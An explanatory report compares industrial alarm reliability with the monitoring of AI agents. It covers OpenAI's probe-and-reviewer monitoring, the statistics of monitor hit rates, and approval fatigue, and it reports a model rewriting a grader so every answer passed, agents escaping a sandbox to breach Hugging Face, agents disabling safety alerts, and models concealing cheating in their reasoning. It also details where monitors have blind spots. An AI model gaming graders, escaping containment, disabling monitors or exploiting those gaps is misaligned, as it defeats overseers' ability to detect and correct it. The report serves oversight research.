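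To estimate β, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For process transmitters, which measure levels, pressures, temperatures and flows, they suggested a β of 15 percent, compared with 6 percent in a 2013 industry handbook. The table applies both figures to the example, assuming a complete yearly test.

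| Arrangement | Share of time with no working alarm | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.88% | 77 |
| Two alarms, no shared causes | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two alarms, β = 6% | 0.06% | 5 |
| Two alarms, β = 15% | 0.14% | 12 |

With a β of 15 percent, the second alarm makes the protection about 6 times as good, not 86, and shared causes account for 95 percent of the remaining time without an alarm. A third alarm of the same kind would hardly help. The company would do better to choose a different kind of sensor, with its own power supply, and have different people maintain it.

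The right value of β for a particular site is uncertain. Hauge and colleagues found no shared failures for some types of equipment at some installations and a very high proportion at others. At FirstEnergy, the program was still stalled when the computers transferred it to the backup server, so the backup gave no protection against that fault and β for it was effectively 100 percent.

### Faults that automatic control hides

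A working alarm can stay silent because automatic control is holding the reading it monitors steady, as when a pump speeds up to compensate for a clogging pipe. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and two aircraft accidents show how it works.

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

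Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737, crashed into the Java Sea on 9 January 2021 after a similar sequence. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, friction or binding kept the right thrust lever from moving back when the automatic system needed less power, so the system moved the left lever back further to compensate. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the left. Satcom Guru (2022) shows from the published flight data that the autopilot applied more and more right wheel to turn right. According to AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*, the investigators concluded that the pilots relied too much on the automation and believed they were still turning right when the aircraft was rolling left.

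An autopilot designed with Bainbridge's remedy would warn the crew when it had to hold the wheel far to one side, even if the plane was still flying a steady course. Such a warning can be a false alarm, because a strong gust may require the same correction as a failing engine.

The Sriwijaya aircraft had a device for part of this job. It was supposed to disconnect the automatic throttle when the two engines' thrust became too uneven. It acted late because it received too low a value for the position of the spoilers, which are panels on the wings. The safeguard therefore also had a hidden fault, which a heartbeat from the device would probably not have revealed.

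### Failing obviously

People who are tired or overloaded can often keep working, though less well. Engineers of Bainbridge's time called this "graceful degradation" and listed it as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge did not want computers to imitate it. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

FirstEnergy's control room did the opposite. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds, and the charts kept drawing the last valid value, so an operator who glanced at them would have seen plausible numbers. NERC's current standard requires grid operators to have criteria for judging the quality of their data and a way to show staff that quality. A display might change the colour of any reading that has not updated within a set time.

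An automatic system can make its failure obvious without failing abruptly. If an autopilot disconnected at the first sign of uneven thrust, the pilots would notice, but they might suddenly have to control an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. It would be safer for the autopilot to keep flying while warning them that it was nearing the limit of what it could compensate for. For a process that can stop safely, however, an immediate shutdown may be the clearest signal.

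### Where the checking stops

If "alarms on alarms" means alarms that monitor other alarms, Bainbridge's advice sets no limit on the number of layers. Engineers stop adding layers when another one would reduce risk less than improving the existing ones.

If the single alarm that was dead for 77 hours a year had a heartbeat that caught 90 percent of its failures, the other 10 percent would still leave it dead and unnoticed for nearly 8 hours a year. If the heartbeat monitor failed as often as the alarm, independently of it, and was also tested yearly, the two would be dead together for less than one extra hour a year. A second monitor for the first could remove no more than that hour, whereas better end-to-end tests could reduce the nearly 8 hours.

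The result changes if the alarm and its monitor share a server. If 15 percent of the failures the heartbeat should catch also stop the monitor, this adds about 10 hours a year, so moving the monitor to a separate computer helps far more than adding another monitor. It also helps to keep the monitor much simpler than the system it watches. For example, a timer that sounds unless something resets it has few ways to fail.

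A person usually does the last check, but a scheduled test avoids the problem Bainbridge began with, because no one has to watch for a rare event. An operator who triggers a test alarm at the start of each shift knows when to expect it and will notice if it doesn't come. Operators may still log a test they haven't done. A plant can make this harder by having each test alarm display a different number that the operator must enter in the log.

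## Automated alerts about AI agents

A technician can test a tank alarm because everyone agrees when it should sound. It is much less clear when an alert about an AI agent should go off. The agent mostly writes code and runs commands, and the same command can be what the user wanted in one session and a serious breach of the rules in another.

### What there is to watch

An agent asked to repair a program reads some files, writes out its reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps. The transcript of the session contains the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning (often called the chain of thought), and every tool call and its result. A monitor can also use evidence outside the transcript, such as network logs or the numerical activity inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how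 well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of what a monitor should catch. In a test, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared some software with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. The final score would have looked excellent, but the transcript contained the change and the reason for it.

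People cannot read all of this material. In July 2026, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to confine them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. If every transcript were a million tokens long, one person working full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to investigate instead and spent roughly $400,000 on them. The investigation covered only one incident, and the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong.

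Checking an agent's commands one at a time would be quicker than reading the whole session, but it misses failures that are visible only across a sequence of commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and sometimes took a series of individually acceptable steps towards a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue.

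### One model reading another's work

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its own staff used. It used a monitor model, an AI model that reads another AI system's activity and flags suspected problems. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, identifies the monitor as GPT-5.4 Thinking, running at its maximum reasoning effort. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of interactions. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

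Suppose a monitor like this reads 20 million sessions in five months and flags 1,000 of them. That is 1 session in 20,000, or about seven alerts a day. The company can work out from this rate how many reviewers it needs, but not how good the monitor is. Each row of the table below describes a monitor that raises 1,000 alerts.

| Real failures | Flagged | Missed | False alerts | Hit rate | Predictive value |
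|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 9,000 | 900 | 8,100 | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 910 | 90% | 9% |
| 900 | 90 | 810 | 910 | 10% | 9% |

Reviewers can find the predictive value by reading the 1,000 flagged sessions, but to find the hit rate they would also have to search the sessions that the monitor passed. In the second row, about 1 in 2,500 of those contains a failure, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would find no failures about two times in three. The company would face the same difficulty if the monitor never raised an alert at its highest severity, because it could not tell whether no failure that severe had occurred or the monitor had missed one.

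OpenAI had one independent check on the monitor. It said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. But those reports aren't a fair sample of all failures, because employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and a monitor is likely to flag the same conspicuous cases. The check may therefore overstate the hit rate, since it leaves out failures that both the employees and the monitor missed.

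### How often monitor models are right

Hall and Thompson measured hit rates directly, using transcripts that people at METR had already labelled. They asked several models to find reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score (as o3 did), and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of normal transcripts raised an alert, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

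These hit rates are impressive, but a 5 percent false alarm rate is very high for a large company. If 1 session in 10,000 contained sandbagging, only about 1 alert in 630 would be real. A monitor that flagged just 1 session in 20,000 would need a far stricter threshold, and would catch a much smaller share of failures unless it was much more sensitive than the models in this test.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. If a monitor has a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F and flags a share A of all sessions, the estimated base rate is

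p = (A − F) / (H − F).

With H at 80 percent, F at 5 percent and 6 percent of sessions flagged, p is about 1.3 percent. But this method works badly for rare failures. If the true base rate were 1 in 10,000, the failures would raise the share of flagged sessions by less than 0.01 percentage points. An error of 0.1 percentage points in measuring F would be about 13 times as large, so the company would learn almost nothing about how common the failures are.

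The sandbagging examples may also differ from what an agent would do unprompted, because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing traces of the instruction from its reasoning. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. A refusal is harmless if somebody sees it, but if the software counted a missing verdict as "no problem found", the monitor would have failed without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

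### Screening first, then investigating

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving the user or acting without permission. The system has four stages, which OpenAI numbers from zero, followed by a human response.

The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. In the second stage, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The investigator can read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated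 environment to test the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

Running the probes first saves computing, because they need less of it than the investigations do. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. As with the pump company's two sensors, later stages remove false alarms but can also remove an alert about a real failure.

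OpenAI also separates cases that need a response from those that only need study, much as a control room logs events that require no action. Its security investigators look for cases where someone may have to intervene, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. Its alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should understand better, even if it poses no immediate danger. Without this division, the person on call might have to consider every odd piece of reasoning.

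### Checking what the first stage passed

The reviewer model also receives a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

The sample lets the company estimate how many failures the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass ten million sessions, of which 1,000 contain a failure. The reviewer reads 500,000 of those sessions, including about 50 with failures. If it finds 40 and later stages confirm them, the company can multiply by 20 and estimate that the probes missed 800. This works only if the sample is random. If OpenAI sent the reviewer the sessions that looked most suspicious, it would probably find more failures, but it could no longer scale the number up so simply.

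In this example the estimate is 200 too low because the reviewer overlooked a fifth of the failures in the sample, and failures that both the probes and the reviewer miss are not counted. The sample is also a poor safety net, since reviewing it uncovered only 40 of the 1,000 failures that had passed the first stage. It is useful because it helps the company decide whether to retrain the probes or lower their threshold.

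Two kinds of work skip the probes: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding good results, and internal use of Codex, the company's coding tool. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes". All this activity goes straight to the reviewer model, so the 5 percent sample does not apply to it, and an estimate of what the probes miss would not cover it. For some other workloads, the security investigator skips the last automated stage and alerts a person directly.

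*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also put cheap screening first. Both use probes before more expensive checks, and the probes cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers based on language models. These systems look for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards. A user types in a jailbreak, whereas an agent's failure can develop over hours of unprompted work, so success at catching jailbreaks is only weak evidence that similar systems would catch agents' failures.

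### When the alert reaches a person

A reviewer model can raise an alert only when it reads the session. For reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, OpenAI runs the review at the end of each turn (when the agent hands control back) and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. Because a turn can last a long time, the company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. If problems begin at random times, a 30-minute interval delays detection by 15 minutes on average and 30 at most, plus the time the review takes.

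NDTV Profit reports that when paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from paging people round the clock for every workload. It pages staff at any hour for alerts from frontier training, never for alerts from internal Codex use, and only in working hours for alerts from other work.

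This is a sensible way to protect the people on call from alarm fatigue, but with a 40-hour working week, it makes the alerts much slower for more than three-quarters of the week. An alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI has partly automated the response, as Bainbridge recommended when people have too little time. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work at once, and the company is developing a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm would then waste some computing time, which is easier to accept than leaving a critical alert unanswered all weekend.

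When customers outside OpenAI use its models, the customer usually responds to the alerts. OpenAI watches some external use of its most capable models but does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation where the software supports this and show the user what it found. A business can have alerts sent to its security team, which may know better than OpenAI whether the agent had permission. But an individual user who wanted the agent to finish the job may quickly click past the warning.

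### An alert in September and a replay of July

In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could therefore investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

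This was a real event on a live system, so the 18 minutes include a person's response as well as the software's. But it is only one case, and it is known because the monitors caught it. The alert also came from frontier training, the only work for which OpenAI pages people at any hour, so the same alert from another workload might have waited until morning.

In July, by contrast, these monitors sent no alert because OpenAI had not switched them on for the evaluations in which the agents escaped. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites OpenAI's claim in its incident report that its current monitoring would have spotted the early activity and alerted security staff over a day before the breach if it had been on.

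OpenAI later tested the claim by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with its strengthened monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result shows that the present monitors can detect this behaviour, which was not certain in advance. It also suggests that a person would have had ample time to read the alert, check it and stop the run.

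The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after July, knowing what had happened, so they may do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay of a single incident also cannot show the false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every session would have passed the test too, but staff would soon have stopped reading its alerts. Interpreting the result requires knowing how many alerts the same settings produce in an ordinary week.

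The replay also doesn't show that a person would have responded in time. The July incident took place during an evaluation, not frontier training. If staff are paged about evaluations only in working hours, as Diario TI's account implies, an alert on a Friday night might have gone unanswered until after the breach, unless the system had paused the work automatically.

In an earlier replay, before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new whole-session monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the previous safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But the model did not necessarily repeat what it had done before, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild each situation perfectly. Replaying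 a fixed record avoids that problem, but it cannot show how agents would react if someone paused them or blocked their next step.

A more convincing test would take incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen and hide them among thousands of ordinary sessions, with the usual staff on call and unaware of the test. OpenAI says it evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October account included no detection rates, according to Diario TI.

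METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from outside in a three-week pilot that began on 21 July. They examined the version in use before the expansion. They found several weaknesses and estimated that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says that it has corrected most of the weaknesses and is still working on one, but the testers did not assess the later changes. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary.

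In March OpenAI had estimated the unmonitored share at about 0.1 percent. If the later estimate is right, coverage was for up to three months far lower than the company believed, and the alerts that did arrive did not reveal this. Regular end-to-end tests with a known violation, run across different kinds of session, might have exposed the gap sooner. In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

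### What counts as abnormal

The engineers who reviewed the feed tank could agree that 80 cubic metres was too high. Most of what agents do has no such agreed limit, because companies use agents so that they can choose their own way of doing a task. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, calls this freedom "delegated discretion". An agent that deletes a directory may be tidying up as the user asked or destroying someone else's work. The monitor has to infer what the user permitted, and the user may never have considered the question.

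People can disagree about what should raise an alarm even when they have the whole transcript. When OpenAI tested its whole-session monitor on the long-running model, the monitor missed an attempt to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, and OpenAI rated that miss as low severity. Another company might have wanted an alarm for it. If OpenAI had wanted one too, the monitor's hit rate would have been lower for the same output.

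Some rules for agents are as definite as a tank limit. For example, an agent in an isolated environment should not reach the internet for any reason. The September alert and the first sign of trouble in July both concerned a boundary of this kind, and both were detected quickly. A monitor might not be as quick to notice an agent misleading its user about a test result, because that doesn't involve crossing a clear boundary.

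Control-room engineers also know most of the ways a tank can fail, so they can choose an alarm for each, whereas developers learn about many of an agent's failures only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looks for these failures by having a model analyse how users respond to the AI system's work. If a user complains that the agent has changed the wrong file, the complaint is evidence of a failure even if no one had listed it in advance. The method depends on users noticing the failure, and by then the harm may be done, so it is better for finding new things to watch than for raising an urgent alarm.

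OpenAI also has auditing agents search for failures. They change the task or its setting, see how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its monitors would catch such behaviour. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour in real use, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

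### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

Two AI models from the same company are less independent than a float and a pressure gauge in the same tank, where a stuck float does not make the gauge stick. The models may have learned from much of the same text and been through similar training, so an argument that persuaded the agent may also persuade the monitor. METR found something similar when it investigated the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used as an analyst, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

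Suppose an agent decides that a restriction doesn't apply to its task and explains why. The explanation can reveal the violation to a monitor, but it can also persuade the monitor to excuse it. If it does, more monitoring stages of the same kind may not help, just as a second tank alarm adds little when one cause can disable both.

The obvious remedy, a monitor from a different family of models, may catch fewer real cases if that model is weaker. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI noted that this was partly because it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. A company could use both a strong monitor and a dissimilar one, but it would get more false alarms if either could raise an alert. Hall and Thompson consider it an open question whether a model can fairly audit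 another from the same company, and have begun to study it.

A different kind of evidence should help more than a second opinion on the same text. OpenAI's probes read the model's internal activity, and its last automated stage uses network logs. If an agent's transcript describes a harmless calculation but the log records a connection to an outside server, the investigator doesn't have to judge whether the agent's explanation is plausible. Reinforcement learning and internal Codex use skip the probes, so there is less independent evidence in those cases.

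### Agents that change from one model to the next

Engineers can use a measurement of a pump's normal vibration for years, but a developer may replace an agent's model within months, and the new model can fail in new ways. The long-running model that OpenAI paused had kept looking for a way around obstacles where earlier models gave up, and the company's existing evaluations had not revealed this. In its account of measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

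Training can also make misbehaviour harder to see. If a model earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals that it is cheating, it may learn to leave the cheating out of the reasoning instead of stopping. OpenAI has observed this, so when a training example sets off a monitor, it keeps the example in the training data and leaves the reward unchanged. But the training may then go on rewarding the cheating. OpenAI also says that some advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, so a monitor that reads it could become less sensitive even if nobody changes its settings.

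If alerts fall after a new model arrives, the model may be misbehaving less, or it may be misbehaving in ways that the monitor does not recognise. To tell these apart, the developer has to measure the monitor's hit rate again for each new model, usually by staging failures.

Staged tests are less reliable with AI agents than with pumps, because an agent may recognise the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real coding sessions. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of cases in the test and 5 to 24 percent in real use.

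All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Misunderstanding the test's aim seems to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as being to respect warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they supposed it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models are too few to establish a general rule. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

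A failure staged to test a monitor may not look like a real one. If the agent's reasoning mentions a test, the monitor reads that too, and may treat the case as more or less serious because of it. An airport can project a convincing image of a knife into a real bag because a knife, unlike an agent, does not react to being in a test. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed, but inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies can still reveal the test. Newer models may also easily recognise test environments that seemed real to the previous generation.

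Agents can also interfere with the alarm. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a monitoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Unlike a pump, which cannot change the settings of its own vibration sensor, an agent may be able to change the system that monitors it. A company that runs agents therefore has to keep them from reaching the monitor, its settings, the route by which alerts travel, and the heartbeat or test that would reveal a failure.

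## Human approval of agent actions and machine sorting of alerts

If the agents that turned off OpenAI's alerts had needed permission to change those settings, a person might have stopped them beforehand. Many coding agents need permission for at least some actions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete a folder. The software that runs the agent first checks the command against a set of rules or has an AI model score its risk. If the command looks harmless, the software carries it out. Otherwise, it pauses the agent and shows an approval prompt so the developer can approve or reject the command.

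An approval prompt alerts the reviewer before the agent acts, and the agent waits for the answer. A slow reviewer therefore delays the work but doesn't make it less safe, whereas a nurse who responds late to an alarm can put the patient at risk. The danger is that the reviewer approves a harmful action.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person asked to approve an agent's action is usually the user who wants the job finished. That person has to assess the agent's next step while thinking about their own goal. They may also develop approval fatigue, where they stop paying close attention after approving one prompt after another.

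### What an approval rate can show

Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, and 5 of the proposed actions would do harm. A perfect reviewer would approve 995 of them, or 99.5 percent. A careless reviewer who rejected five harmless actions and approved all the harmful ones would have the same approval rate. The rate depends mainly on how often the agent proposes something harmful, so a high rate doesn't show that people are careless, only that most prompts interrupted someone for an action they were willing to allow. That may be a reason to ask less often.

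The share of harmful actions that reviewers reject would be a better measure, but with only five harmful actions, one mistake changes it by 20 percentage points. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests also looking at how long reviewers take to decide. If they answer faster and faster while approving as much as before, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention may be fading. But a developer who has seen the same test command fifty times has good reason to approve it quickly, so response times are ambiguous too.

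Careless approvals could also affect later versions of the agent. If a developer counts approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not include measurements of it.

### Long plans with rare errors

Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan before the agent starts. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen compares this practice with Bainbridge's advice on rare events and concludes that it is probably the worst possible display for someone who has to catch occasional errors. The plans are often 50 or 100 lines long, and sometimes several hundred. Most are fine, but when one contains a mistake, the mistake may be far down the page and written as confidently as the rest.

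If each plan had 100 lines and one plan in 50 contained a single bad line, a reviewer would read 5,000 lines for every bad one. Nothing in the plan marks the bad line, whereas a control-room alarm directs the operator to a particular tank.

Friedrichsen did not test his argument with an experiment, but it fits the finding that people searching for rare targets stop too soon, even when they can look for as long as they like. He accepts that office workers seldom have to respond within seconds, while chemical plant operators might. But he thinks the pressure can be similar, because a company that buys agents for their speed loses much of the benefit if someone reads every plan carefully.

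A reviewer who approves a plan also assumes that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Even a reviewer who reads every line correctly can miss a harmful action that was never in the plan, so the software needs to check commands as the agent issues them.

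### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions might make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

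The scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones poorly. To send every dangerous action to the reviewer, the software had to send nearly all the safe ones too. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how well the reviewer worked, which Turan described with the formula

r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)].

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Under this formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards, and never recovers.

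| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety peaked when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of the actions. The study had no human reviewers, and Turan states that the peak follows from the fatigue he assumed. If the reviewer's accuracy stayed constant, sending one more action for review could never do harm, because even a poor review is better than none. Turan chose the rate of decline and the 20 percent floor without measuring either.

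The peak also depends on the software choosing actions better than chance. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 has a 56 percent chance of catching it. If the software sends only 30 and the dangerous action is among them, the reviewer catches it 99 percent of the time on average. But if the software picks those 30 at random, they include the dangerous action only 30 percent of the time, so the overall chance of catching it falls to about 30 percent. Showing the reviewer only 30 actions improves safety here only if they include the dangerous one more than about 56 percent of the time.

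Two-thirds of the actions Turan used were dangerous, so we can learn little from his percentages about agents that rarely fail. Reviewers of such agents would probably also be less accurate from the start, because of the prevalence effect. His labels are debatable as well. When he had an AI model classify the actions, it labeled 45 of them safe in the role of a cautious reviewer and 87 in the role of a pragmatic one.

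The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. When the software sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. When it sent only 26 percent, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100. The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer. A threshold high enough to limit the reviewer's fatigue might let that action run automatically, and the attacker would then need no routine actions.

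Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had measured such a curve for agent actions. In an experiment, researchers could show people different numbers of prompts per hour, place a few harmful actions early or late in the session, and give some groups a rest break. That would show whether accuracy falls with the number of prompts, with time, or mainly because harmful actions are rare.

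### AI models that sort security alerts

Security operations centres, where analysts look for attacks on computer networks, already use software to filter what people see. Their work starts with triage, in which someone dismisses each alert or passes it on for a fuller investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well AI models triaged 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. The models could search the network's records before deciding.

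The researchers tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. In the simplest, the model made a few searches and answered in one pass. In the others, it let each result guide the next search, took a vote among three investigations, reviewed its own answer, or wrote and answered checking questions. The share of attack alerts it wrongly dismissed ranged from 40.4 percent with the simplest method to 70.2 percent with the checking questions. It sent between 8.5 and 14 percent of alerts to analysts. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

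Tsegai and colleagues traced the errors to how the models handled evidence. The method in which each result guided the next search dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when no search found any records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. Alerts for which no search found records made up about a third of the wrongly dismissed attacks. An empty result may mean only that the model searched the wrong hour or machine. The empty searches may not have caused all the errors in these cases, since an attack that leaves few records is also harder to recognise.

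Self-review made the models' decisions less accurate. When the models reviewed their own answers, they corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones. With checking questions, they corrected 25 and reversed 132. The models also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before passing it on, although a dismissed alert might not be examined again.

The researchers then built a system that divides the work among agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the decision, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. The system wrongly dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 percent) and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. Because 18 percent of all alerts came from the attack, only about a dozen of those sent to analysts would have been harmless.

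The debate between agents probably explains little of the improvement in catching attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught as many as the full system. The other two agents mainly removed false alarms.

The main test was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than the new system did. Such a filter would be unreliable in a real network, where these errors also happen for ordinary reasons. Still, the five standard methods missed many alerts that it would have caught in this test, and the new system's 3.1 percent may not hold for less obvious attacks.

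Nearly all of the attack alerts came from repetitive scanning of a website. Only five came from scanning for services or gaining extra privileges on a machine, and the new system missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but an intruder gaining privileges is much closer than website scanning to the rare, serious event that an analyst most needs to see. In a second simulated attack with more varied steps, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

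### Where the misses go

An analyst can catch only the attacks that the sorter passes on. If the best of the five standard methods had sorted the alerts, even an analyst who never made a mistake would have seen only 60 percent of the attack alerts. A tired analyst who read all 1,247 alerts and missed a third of the attacks would have caught more. The new system raises the limit to 97 percent, so sorting would help unless the analyst already caught nearly every attack.

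Sorting therefore moves much of the risk of missing an attack from the tired analyst to the sorter, where misses are harder to notice. The analyst handles a short list of mostly real attacks and has no reason to suspect that others are missing. A high rate of correct dismissals can be falsely reassuring. About 92 percent of the alerts that the best standard method dismissed were harmless, but the other 8 percent, 91 alerts, were for attacks. A centre could have analysts read a random sample of dismissed alerts, as OpenAI's reviewer model does with activity that the company's probes don't flag.

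Using several sorting methods helps less than their separate results suggest. If the five methods had made unrelated mistakes, about 9 attack alerts would have got past all five, but 26 did. Sending analysts every alert that at least one method flagged would have caught 88 percent of the attack alerts, but it would also have sent them 143 harmless ones.

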